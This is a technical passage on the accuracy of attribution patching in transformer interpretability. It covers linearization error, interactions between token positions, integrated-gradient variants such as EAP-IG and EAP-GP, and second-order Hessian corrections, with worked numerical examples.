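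There is little independent evidence on GradDrop. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison but tested their own implementation of AtP\* on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. It lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons before their activation function. However, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they list it as requiring the same compute as plain attribution patching. Neither matches the procedure Kramár and colleagues describe, so the result may be weak evidence about the original method.

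GradDrop can also give a nonzero score to a component whose true effect is zero. In a 12-layer model, if one later layer exactly cancels a component's direct effect of 1.00, activation patching gives 0 but GradDrop gives 0.09. This is an error if the goal is to predict activation patching, but a researcher looking for components whose effects are hidden by later layers might prefer the nonzero score.

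### Layers that undo the previous layer's output

Opposing effects may be normal in many models. In September 2026, Patrawala and colleagues reported that a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer added to the stream. They computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average for adjacent layers was around −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If two adjacent outputs have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern.

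Training produces this behaviour. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. The later layer also responds directly to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer sometimes switched from opposing it to partly restoring it.

To see which directions a layer reverses, they used B, the Jacobian of what the layer adds to the stream, excluding the skip connection. The Jacobian in the error recursion is then J = I + B, where the identity matrix I represents the skip connection. They took the symmetric part of B and looked at the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer's output was largest, which together accounted for only a little over 15% of that output's variance. The corresponding eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 for pairs of layers with the reversal, and around 0 for pairs without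 it.

The recursion suggests what these values could mean for linearization error, which Patrawala and colleagues do not discuss. J reduces a deviation along an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue −1 to zero, so any old error in that direction disappears. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, the old error grows by half. Reversal could also limit new error. A layer's remainder is part of what that layer writes to the stream, so the next layer may remove some of it. Reversal also shrinks the true deviation, and halving that deviation reduces the quadratic part of the next remainder to a quarter.

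An error can shrink in absolute terms and still grow relative to the deviation that remains. Suppose a layer responds to a deviation d with −d + 0.05d², and the skip connection adds d back. If d is 1, the true deviation afterwards is 0.05 but the linear estimate is 0, so the error is as large as the remaining deviation. This is the same problem as with direct and indirect effects, since the skip connection carries the direct effect and the layer's response opposes it. Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop only on Pythia models, which are not among the seven families, so it is unclear whether GradDrop would help more in models where adjacent layers routinely oppose each other.

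The eigenvalues also cannot establish that errors shrink, because they come from the symmetric part of B. They measure how much of a deviation survives in its original direction, but a layer can also turn the deviation into a new direction. For example, if B has rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1), both eigenvalues of its symmetric part are −1, so the layer seems to remove the deviation completely. But I + B maps (1, 0) to (0, 2), so it rotates the deviation by 90 degrees and doubles its length. Measuring the length of J·d for deviations from real patches would show whether this happens in practice.

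In GPT-2, which has no reversal between layers, the Hessian changes much faster for patches to early layers than for patches to late ones. In Gemma, which does have reversal, the Hessian changes at about the same rate whichever layer is patched. This is consistent with reversal keeping irregularities from building up, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. Comparing the layerwise breakdown of the error for similar patches in several models with and without reversal would be a better test.

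## How error spreads and interacts across token positions

The error recursion treats the residual streams at all token positions as one long vector. This hides how a patch at one position affects the others, and why scores computed one position at a time can fail to predict the effect of changing several positions together.

### From one position to all later ones

Patching the residual stream at position j just before an attention block changes the query, key and value at j. The query affects only the head's output at j, but the key and value can affect its output at j and every later position. Positions before j don't change, because with causal attention each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. After the block, the residual streams at j and all later positions can differ from the base run. These differences can change the keys and values in the next block, which spreads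 the change again.

A change at position j can reach later positions only through attention, but it can take many routes because it can stop at positions along the way. If the final position is 10 tokens after j and the model has 12 attention blocks left, the change can pass through 352,716 different sequences of positions. Most of these routes probably carry very little of the change, since each step multiplies it by an attention weight. A single backward pass sums the first-order contributions of all the routes.

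### Errors at the receiving positions

Take a patch δ to one head's key at position j. Let Δhᵢ be the true change in the head's output at position i, Jᵢⱼδ the linear estimate of that change, and Gᵢ the gradient of the metric with respect to that output. The attribution patching estimate is a sum over the receiving positions:

Δ̂ = Σᵢ Gᵢ · Jᵢⱼδ

The linearization error is a similar sum, plus a term R for the error that arises after the head:

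Δ − Δ̂ = Σᵢ Gᵢ · (Δhᵢ − Jᵢⱼδ) + R

If the patch changes a value instead of a key, every term in the sum is zero, because the head's output is linear in its values. If it changes a key, the terms can be positive or negative. In the following example, two later queries attend to the same key, and the patch lowers the key's score by 2 for both. The score gap is how far the key's score is above those of the other positions.

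| Query | Score gap | True change in weight | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 0 | −0.381 | −0.210 | −0.171 |
| B | 0 → −2 | −0.381 | −0.500 | 0.119 |

If the metric rises by 1 per unit of attention weight at both queries, the errors mostly cancel. The true effect is −0.762 and the estimate is −0.710, which is only 7% off, although the separate estimates are off by 45% and 31%. If the metric still rises at query A but falls by 1 per unit of weight at query B, the true effects cancel to zero while the errors add up to give an estimate of 0.290. An accurate total therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate at each receiving position, and the estimate for the same patch could be much less accurate under a different metric.

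The query-key fix recomputes the softmax for every receiving query, so it removes both errors in the table. It does not remove R, which depends on all the receiving positions together. After one attention block, a patch at one position has changed the activations at many positions, and later layers can respond to the combination of those changes.

### Scores summed over positions

Many automatic circuit discovery methods give each edge a single score for the whole prompt by adding its scores at all positions. An edge that scores 1.0 at one position and −0.9 at another then gets a total of 0.1, even if both scores are exact.

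To measure how much this matters for GPT-2 Small on IOI, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the sum of their signed scores over positions and again by the sum of their absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. Summing can also favour edges with small effects at many positions over an edge with a large effect at one. When they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position, the top 1% differed by 17.5%.

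Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which run through a head's queries, keys and values. To score one of these edges, PEAP patches the query, key or value, recomputes the head's output at the receiving position, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that position. PEAP therefore computes the softmax exactly, as the query-key fix does, and gives each receiving position its own score.

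On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of circuits without positions while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference is by definition, because an edge in a circuit without positions counts at every position. The comparison also changes several things at once, so we can't use it to measure how much the recomputed softmax helped.

Prompts of different lengths are also a problem because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans by role, such as the subject, and add up the scores within each span. Scores with opposite signs can still cancel in this sum, or when averaged over prompts.

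Position-specific scores also show how attribution is distributed across the prompt. On a task with a repeated sequence of tokens, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 64–74% of the attribution in five models was at the position where the model makes its prediction. A score summed over positions may therefore mostly reflect that one position on such a task, though these percentages are based on estimated effects rather than exact ones.

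### Interaction between patched positions

Now suppose the researcher patches n positions in the same layer together, with patches δ₁ to δₙ. The joint effect is

Δ_joint = Σᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the gradient at position i, and Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian that describes how that gradient changes with the activation at position j. The terms with gᵢ are the attribution patching scores. The terms with Hᵢᵢ are the curvature of each position's own effect, which activation patching includes when it patches that position alone. The terms with Hᵢⱼ, where i ≠ j, are interactions between positions. They appear only when both positions change, so adding up single-position scores omits them even when every score is exact.

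Attention creates these interactions in three ways. The softmax divides a fixed total weight among positions, the score multiplies one position's query by another's key, and the head multiplies its weights by the values. As an example of the second, suppose a query and a key are single numbers, both equal to 1, so their score is 1. Raising only one of them to 3 adds 2 to the score, but raising both adds 8.

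Competition in the softmax can produce a much larger gap. Suppose three keys have scores of 4, 4 and 0 for a given query and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output. This is a milder case of the redundancy between positions that GIM is designed to handle.

| Scores after the patch | Output | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 (no patch) | 0.991 | – | – |
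| 0, 4, 0 | 0.982 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.982 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 | −0.324 | −0.036 |

Lowering one score mostly shifts weight to the other key with a value of 1, while lowering both moves a third of the weight to the key with a value of 0. The two single effects add up to only −0.017, so interaction accounts for about 95% of the joint effect. The linear estimate is twice the actual effect for either patch alone and a ninth of the actual effect for both together.

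Including second derivatives brings the estimate for the joint patch to −0.107, only about a third of the true effect. Almost all of the change comes from the off-diagonal term, which is −0.071. The two curvature terms add less than 0.001.

Zhang and Wang note that interactions affect the results for a whole circuit but not the ranking of single components. Their error guarantee for a group of components applies to the sum of the single effects. In the example, even a perfect estimate of that sum would be −0.017. They also say that measuring the interactions between n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. For positions in one layer, n products are enough, because the product of the full Hessian with the patch at position i contains a part for every other position j. The dot product of that part with δⱼ is the off-diagonal term for the pair.

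Interactions matter when researchers use single-position scores to choose a group of positions. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) score the tokens in a model's written reasoning, delete the lowest-scoring ones, up to half of the total, and then train the model on the shortened text. One of their two scores estimates how much the log probability of the correct answer would fall if a single token's residual stream were set to zero. If a number appears twice, each copy could look unnecessary because the other is still there, and the method might delete both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores miss interactions among tokens. Even so, models trained on the shortened text generally kept more of their accuracy than models trained on text shortened with other ways of choosing tokens.

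### The joint-patch test

A researcher can measure the interaction directly by comparing single patches with a joint patch:

1. Choose the positions, the layer and the component to patch, and record the metric on the base run.
2. Patch each position alone and add up the true effects, which gives ΣΔᵢ.
3. Patch all the positions in one run, which gives Δ_joint.
4. Subtract. The interaction is Δ_joint − ΣΔᵢ.

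For n positions, this takes n + 1 patched runs. With the attribution patching scores Δ̂ᵢ, the total error splits into two parts:

Δ_joint − ΣΔ̂ᵢ = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ) + (Δ_joint − ΣΔᵢ)

The first part is the linearization error of the single scores, and the second is the interaction. In the three-key example, the single scores contribute 0.019 and the interaction contributes −0.307, for a total error of −0.288. A better estimate of each single effect would remove the 0.019 and make the total error slightly larger in magnitude.

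MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, suggest the same comparison for a set of attention heads. They point out that if the two numbers match, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel. If the numbers differ, some of the heads interact, but the test doesn't identify which ones.

Repeating the test on smaller groups of positions can reveal interactions that cancel in the full set. For a single pair, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects. Testing every pair among 20 positions takes 190 joint runs, so it makes sense to start with groups likely to be redundant, such as repeated names.

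Patching the residual stream at every position in one layer gives all later layers exactly the input they receive on the contrasting prompt. The joint effect is therefore the difference in the metric between the two prompts, and measuring it needs no extra run. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the base prompt and 3 on the contrasting one. If the attribution patching scores for that layer add up to 4, they fall 2 short of the total change of 6. This comparison can't separate interaction between positions from errors in the individual scores, and a gap of zero could still come from errors that cancel.

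### Smoothness of attention and sequence length

A longer prompt has more positions that can receive a change, so the error might grow with length. The closest theoretical results concern the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In their argument, a token whose vector is zero attends equally to every position. A small change to that vector shifts its attention, and the resulting change in output grows with the spread of the other vectors, which has no limit. They also designed a variant that bases scores on distance and shares weights between queries and keys. Its Lipschitz constant has a bound that grows in proportion to √N log N for N tokens.

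Normalization keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed range, so this unlimited growth doesn't arise in an ordinary transformer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that within such a range, the Lipschitz constant of attention grows at most like √n with the number of tokens n. Attention can reach this rate when, for example, every position puts all its attention on the same token. If that token's value moves by a distance d, all n outputs move by d, and the combined vector of outputs moves by √n · d.

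They also measured the local Lipschitz constant of single attention layers on texts of length n, from 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT and in GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), so it about doubled when the text was 16 times longer. In trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the normalized vectors were also larger in longer texts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also reports that the known bounds for ordinary attention grow with both sequence length and the magnitude of the input.

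None of this shows that linearization error grows with length. A Lipschitz constant bounds a function's slope, while linearization error depends on how much the slope changes along the patch. For example, when all positions attend to one token, the derivative is as large as √n, but the attention is saturated, so it hardly responds to small patches and the layer is almost exactly linear. The Lipschitz constant also bounds the combined change in the outputs at all positions, whereas most metrics use only the output at the last position.

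### Linearization error in longer prompts

Zhao and colleagues bound the linearization error from setting one token's residual stream h to zero in one layer. The error is at most ½β‖h‖², where β is the largest curvature of the log probability between h and zero. They do not calculate β. The number of tokens does not appear in the bound, but β depends on all the downstream computation, including every later position that attends to the token, so it could grow with sequence length.

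Instead, they checked the linear estimate on eight reasoning chains for grade-school maths problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They shrank one token's residual stream in one layer by various fractions. In the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median effect was within about 10% of the linear estimate. This is encouraging, but a median can hide large errors in both directions. Shrinking a vector is also an unusually mild patch, because the next block's normalization cancels the change unless the stream is shrunk almost to zero.

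They also ranked tokens by the estimated effect of removing them and compared this ranking with one from exact interventions. The two rankings shared 72% of the tokens in their top 30%, where chance would give 30%, and 81% of the tokens in their top half, where chance would give 50%. The estimates combine scores from many layers, so linearization may not cause all of the mismatch.

A simple calculation suggests why length could matter less than one would expect from the number of receiving positions. Suppose each of n queries spreads its attention evenly over n positions, and patching one key raises that key's score by 1 for every query.

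| n | True change in weight per query | Linear estimate per query | Relative error | Sum of errors over n queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1320 | 0.0900 | 32% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.0099 | 41% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 42% | 0.71 |

As the prompt gets longer, the error at each query shrinks almost as fast as the number of queries grows, so the total error levels off even if all the errors push the metric in the same direction. If they push it in random directions, the total shrinks. The relative error stays large, so a small attention weight does not make the linear estimate accurate. The calculation assumes attention is spread more evenly than it usually is, and it covers only one layer.

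Neither Castin and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured linearization error against prompt length. A researcher could do this by inserting irrelevant text after the patched position. Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so the patch stays the same at every length. Running activation patching and attribution patching with 0, 100 and 1,000 inserted tokens would show how the error changes with length. The inserted text may also weaken the true effect, so both the absolute and the relative error are worth recording.

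## Correcting by averaging gradients along a path

Attribution patching uses the gradient at one end of the patch, and most of the errors described so far arise because the gradient changes before the other end. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the gradient along the path between the two ends. For one component, this average gives the exact effect, up to numerical error. But researchers usually want scores for thousands of components, and the version of IG that requires less compute to score them follows a different path and generally converges to different values.

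### The integral along one patch

By the chain rule, the slope of the interpolation sweep's curve m(t) is m′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of the slope is the total change in the metric, which is the activation patching effect:

Δ = m(1) − m(0) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

Since the patch δ is the same at every point, Δ is the dot product of δ and the average gradient along the path. This formula is exact however sharply the later layers respond. In practice, we approximate the integral with a sum over a few points, and this approximation is the only remaining source of error.

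In the saturated attention example, a patch lowers the gap between two scores from 8 to −2, which changes the attention weight by −0.880. The slope is −0.003 at the start of the path and −2.5 at its steepest, where the gap is zero. We can divide the path into equal intervals and take one gradient from each, either at the end nearer the base point, in the middle, or at the far end:

| Number of gradients | Starting endpoints | Midpoints | Far endpoints |
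|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.003 | −0.452 | −1.050 |
| 2 | −0.228 | −1.195 | −0.751 |
| 5 | −0.751 | −0.892 | −0.960 |
| 10 | −0.821 | −0.884 | −0.926 |

Using a single gradient, taken at the starting endpoint, is ordinary attribution patching. With five gradients, taking each at the start of its interval misses 0.130 of the change, while taking each at the midpoint gives an error of 0.011. The slope changes almost linearly within a short interval, so its value at the midpoint is close to its average. Its value at the start is too small wherever the slope is getting steeper, as it is over most of this path. Going from five gradients to ten roughly halves the error for starting endpoints and reduces it by more than two thirds for midpoints.

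Midpoint estimates are unreliable with only one or two midpoints. Two midpoints overshoot here because one lands near the steepest part of the curve and counts for half the path. Combining rules can help. With five intervals, the average of the two endpoint estimates is −0.856. Adding twice the midpoint estimate to that average and dividing by three gives −0.880. This combination is Simpson's rule, and it takes eleven gradients.

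Averaging gradients along a path saves computation only when many components share the same passes. For a single component, activation patching gives the exact effect with one forward pass, while each gradient on the path needs a forward and a backward pass.

### EAP-IG and the path between inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) to make EAP-IG. Their method does not move each edge along its own patch. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, runs the whole network on each blend, and collects the gradients for all edges from one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

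(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ(k)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and gᵥ(k) is the gradient with respect to v's input when the network runs on blend k. The blend contains a fraction k/m of the clean embeddings, with k going from 1 to m. (Hanna and colleagues differentiate a loss, which is the metric with its sign reversed.)

With m = 5, the value used in the EAP-IG paper, EAP-IG needs five forward and backward passes on blended inputs, plus a run on the corrupted input to collect the activations. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so giving each edge its own five-point path would take about 162,000 forward and backward passes.

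But the input path gives a different answer from the edge's own path, even with infinitely many steps. Suppose the input is a single number x, equal to 1 on the base prompt and 3 on the contrasting prompt. Component A outputs x², component B outputs x, and the metric is the product of the two outputs.

| Component | Output on each prompt | Activation patching | Average along own patch | Average along input path |
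|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → 9 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 1 → 3 | 2 | 2 | 8.67 |

When we patch A alone, B stays at 1, so the metric rises by 1 for every unit of A. Along the input path, B rises from 1 to 3, so the average slope for A is 2. Using more steps therefore brings A's score closer to 16, although the effect of patching A alone is 8. Ordinary attribution patching is exact for both components, because the metric is linear in each of them when the other stays fixed.

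A's output also changes unevenly along the path. At the halfway blend, x is 2 and A outputs 4, whereas an even change from 1 to 9 would give 5. EAP-IG doesn't account for this, because it multiplies the average gradient by A's total change. If we instead multiplied the gradient at each step by A's actual change over that step, A would score 17.33, and the two scores would add up to 26, the full difference in output between the prompts. EAP-IG's scores add up to 24.67. So a score inside the network need not equal the component's patching effect, and the scores need not add up to the total effect.

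A third version moves all the components in a layer together along a shared straight path. In the earlier example, where a query and a key each rise from 1 to 3, changing either one alone adds 2 to their attention score, and changing both adds 8. The shared path gives each an attribution of 4. These attributions add up to the joint effect, but each is twice the effect of patching that component alone. Hanna and colleagues mention a method by Marks and colleagues that interpolates component outputs instead of embeddings and performed about as well as EAP-IG. The compute it needs grows with the depth of the model, which suggests that it uses a shared path for each layer.

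Published formulas do not always make clear whether a paper moves neurons one at a time or together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that moves one neuron at a time but reports using only ten backward passes, so many neurons apparently moved together.

The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is zero at the clean prompt but not at the other blends. EAP-IG takes the gradient at the start of each interval along the path, so its points include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one. With KL divergence and five points, one of the five gradients is therefore zero. In the earlier example, where a patch moves a logit difference from 0 to 1 and the KL divergence rises to 0.120, gradients at the five interval starts give an estimate of 0.097, and gradients at the five midpoints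 give 0.120.

### Circuit faithfulness with EAP-IG

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They used a greedy search to select between 30 and 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful, and then removed any component left without inputs or outputs. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the clean prompt with all edges outside the circuit corrupted. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's performance, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt.

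| Task | What the model completes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The recipient's name | EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6; activation patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | The pronoun after a profession | EAP and EAP-IG exceed 0.8 but trail activation patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | A later year | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits |
| Capital–country | The country of a capital city | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
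| Subject–verb agreement | A verb that matches its subject | EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful until they reach 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | A category, such as "gems" for diamonds | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no complete path, so pruning removed everything. Every method except EAP gave a high score to an edge the circuit needs, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. A single underestimated edge can therefore ruin a circuit even if the other scores are reasonable.

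Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's better circuits to its more accurate ranking of roughly the top 50 edges, although EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's scores also correlated better with activation patching, with a coefficient above 0.8 on every task. Consistently smaller linearization error does not explain the improvement, because EAP-IG's total error against activation patching was not reliably lower than EAP's, and the difference was small compared with the errors themselves.

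Another possible reason is that the faithfulness test corrupts most of the network at once, and slopes from partly corrupted runs may describe that situation better than slopes from the clean prompt. If so, using those slopes would help EAP-IG find circuits even though it stops EAP-IG from matching single-edge patching. Hanna and colleagues did not test this. Their activation patching results show that exact single-edge scores are not always best for choosing a circuit, since on hypernymy neither circuit based on those scores became as faithful as the one from EAP-IG with KL divergence.

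Hanna and colleagues also tested whether overlap between circuits predicts faithfulness. EAP's circuits had looked good in earlier work because they shared many components with circuits found by hand, yet several turned out to be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for each of nine tasks on the other tasks, and measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number of components in either circuit. Overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly (0.86), but much of this correlation comes from pairs with almost no overlap or a great deal of it. The circuits for hypernymy and capital–country had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, while the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

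### EAP-GP and saturated parts of the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that, on the IOI task, the gradient of one edge was close to zero in the first and last fifths of a straight path, so some of EAP-IG's five gradients carried almost no information about the edge. EAP-GP instead uses a path that adapts to the model. At each step, it moves the current activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. It then averages the gradients at the points it visits and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

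The EAP-GP paper reports that the method improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7% in tests on six datasets with GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL. That is the largest gain on a single dataset, so the typical gain is smaller. EAP-GP's precision and recall, measured against circuits identified by hand, were similar to or better than those of earlier methods.

EAP-GP is harder to justify as an estimate of the patching effect. The metric really does stay almost constant along a flat stretch, so the small gradients there belong in the integral. If we leave them out but still multiply by the whole patch, the estimate becomes too large. In the attention example, five gradients at gaps of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 give −1.71, about twice the true change.

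For a curved path, the fundamental theorem requires multiplying each gradient by the small step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the total difference, which is correct only for evenly spaced points on a straight line. Each of its steps also has length 1, and the update rule does not ensure that the last one reaches the corrupted activation. The score may still rank edges well, because an edge with a steep slope somewhere along the path could matter in a circuit. The evidence for EAP-GP concerns circuits, not the accuracy of individual scores.

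### A single gradient at the midpoint

When only one gradient can be computed, the midpoint is usually a better place to compute it than the base point. The midpoint slope m′(½) accounts exactly for constant curvature, so the quadratic term of the error disappears. The remaining error depends on the third derivative of the curve. For m(t) = 2t − t², whose total change is 1, the slope is 2 at the base point and 1 at the midpoint. Saturation can still cause a large error at the midpoint. In the attention example, the midpoint estimate is −0.452, but the base-point estimate of −0.003 is worse.

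Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two gradients for patches to whole residual streams. They began with the stream after the last block at the final position, where only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. Their main test used sets containing every prompt pair in both directions. On such a set, averaging the base-point estimates amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path. In theory, the midpoint error should then be half as large as the base-point error, with the opposite sign.

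In an earlier example, swapping two final streams of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.6 changed the logit difference by 6. The base-point derivative gives 4.8 in either direction, which is 1.2 too low. The midpoint derivative gives 6.71, which is 0.71 too high, because the halfway stream is shorter and normalization divides by a smaller scale. The midpoint error is −0.59 times the base-point error, a little beyond the predicted −0.5 because the patch is large. Simpson's rule gives 6.07.

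Across 13 models, the errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 model-task combinations where both were nonzero, and the median ratio was −0.52. The midpoint estimate was typically within 4% of the true effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded Gemma-2-9B from these figures because it passes its logits through a function that limits their size, which made first-order estimates less accurate.

They also patched single positions in earlier layers of six models with up to 1 billion parameters. The midpoint gradient estimated the true effect more accurately than the base-point gradient at 79–86% of the places they examined, depending on the model. It was most accurate in the first layers and near the output. In the layers between, it tended to overestimate the effect, and the typical overestimate for a layer was as high as 5–10%. The predicted ratio of −0.5 does not apply because reversing a pair also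 changes the prompt around the patched position.

These comparisons average effects over prompt pairs, so larger errors on individual pairs could cancel out. They also cover only whole streams, so the midpoint's advantage for heads, neurons, queries and keys is still a prediction from the Taylor expansion. Computing a midpoint gradient for a single patch takes more compute than running the patch. It is worthwhile when one gradient can be used for many estimates, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's work, where it predicts the effect of patching any direction within the stream.

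### Signs of an unreliable average

The simplest way to check whether there are enough steps is to double the number. If the scores or the order of the top components change noticeably, the original number was too small. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps for GPT-2 Small, but a deeper model or a sharper metric may need more.

Another check is exact and takes no further passes. Along the input path, the scores of the token embeddings should add up to the difference in the metric between the two prompts, which is 26 in the example with components A and B. With five steps, gradients taken at the start of each step give the input a score of 21.4, and gradients taken at the midpoints give 25.9. Passing this check means the sum has nearly converged, but it does not show that the scores inside the network are correct. For example, A's score would still converge to 16, while its patching effect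 is 8.

The average converges slowly when the gradients are noisy. Suppose the metric rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, with 50 small ripples of height 0.01 on top. The ripples barely change the metric, but they make its slope vary between about −2.1 and 4.1. An average of five gradients at random points would typically be off by about 1, which is as large as the whole effect. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found integrated gradients noisy in deep models and needed a lot of compute to estimate them accurately. In Llama 3.1 8B, they got better circuits in almost all settings from RelP, which needs only one backward pass, than from a ten-pass average. Noise in the average could explain this, but RelP also changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps, so the comparison does not show that noise is the cause.

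The effect of the artificial activations along a path depends on the path. When a single component moves along its own patch, the integral depends only on the endpoints, so strange behaviour in between cancels out and only makes the sum harder to compute. When the components of a layer share a path, their total still depends only on the endpoints, but each component's share depends on what happens in between. For EAP-IG's scores inside the network, neither the individual scores nor their total depends only on the endpoints. If the model responds unusually to the halfway blend of "nurse" and "man", the gradients there change the edge scores, and adding more steps does not remove the effect.

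Using more steps also does not reduce variation between samples of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats interpretability results as statistical estimates and analyses their variance. For path-averaged scores, this means recomputing them on resampled prompt pairs as well as with more steps. If an edge is in the circuit for one sample but not for another, its place there is uncertain even if its integral has converged on both.

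## Correcting with second derivatives

Integrated gradients samples the gradient at several points because the gradient changes along the patch. The second derivative gives the rate of that change at the base point, so we can also correct the estimate with derivatives taken only in the base run. Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, and add it to the attribution patching estimate. They call this the HVP correction, after the Hessian-vector product Hδ.

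### One second-order step

The Hessian of a 768-dimensional residual stream has almost 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. For one component, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the base prompt and compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), keeping the record of the computation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, treating δ as a constant. This is the attribution patching estimate.
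3. Differentiate g · δ with respect to a. Since H is the derivative of g, the result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of δ with Hδ, halve it and add it to the estimate.

For example, let the activation be two numbers, x and y, and let the metric be x²y. The base values are (1, 2) and the patch adds 1 to each, so the metric rises by 10, from 2 to 12. The gradient is (2xy, x²), or (4, 1) at the base values, so attribution patching estimates a rise of 5. The dot product of the gradient with the patch is 2xy + x², and its gradient is (2y + 2x, 2x), or (6, 2). The dot product of this with the patch is 8, and adding half of that to the first estimate gives 9, which is short of the true rise by the cubic term, 1.

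One step works well for most typical components. In Pythia-410M, it lowered the median relative error from 4.1% to 1.1% for attention heads, from 45.4% to 13.6% for residual streams, and from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after the function, the error only fell from 4.3% to 4.0%. Zhang and Wang attribute this small improvement to the nearly linear response at that point. Near-linearity would explain the small initial error, but not why the correction removed so little of it, since it removed most of a similar error for attention heads. The neurons' remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature at the base point, such as higher-order terms or rounding in very small effects.

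### Where one step fails

In the saturated attention example, where the gap between two scores falls from 8 to −2, one second-order step gives an estimated change of −0.020, while the true change is −0.880. In the flat part of the softmax, the slope and the second derivative are both proportional to the small weight left on the other positions, so both approach zero as that weight shrinks.

This example conflicts with a claim by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, that second-order methods "remain informative even when gradients vanish". Their method scores input tokens partly by how strongly the gradient reacts to random changes in a token's embedding. This sensitivity measure has no sign, so it is not a correction to attribution patching. One of their examples of a vanishing gradient is log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z. Moving z from −8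 to 2 raises this function by 2.127, but its slope and second derivative at −8 are both about 0.0003, so a second-order estimate gives 0.020. Their argument uses a Taylor formula that evaluates the Hessian at an unspecified point between two inputs, where the curvature can be large, whereas their score evaluates it at the input itself.

The claim does hold when the metric is at a minimum and its gradient is therefore zero, as with KL divergence from the unpatched output. In the earlier example, where a patch moves a logit difference from 0 to 1, the quadratic term gives 0.125, close to the true value of 0.120.

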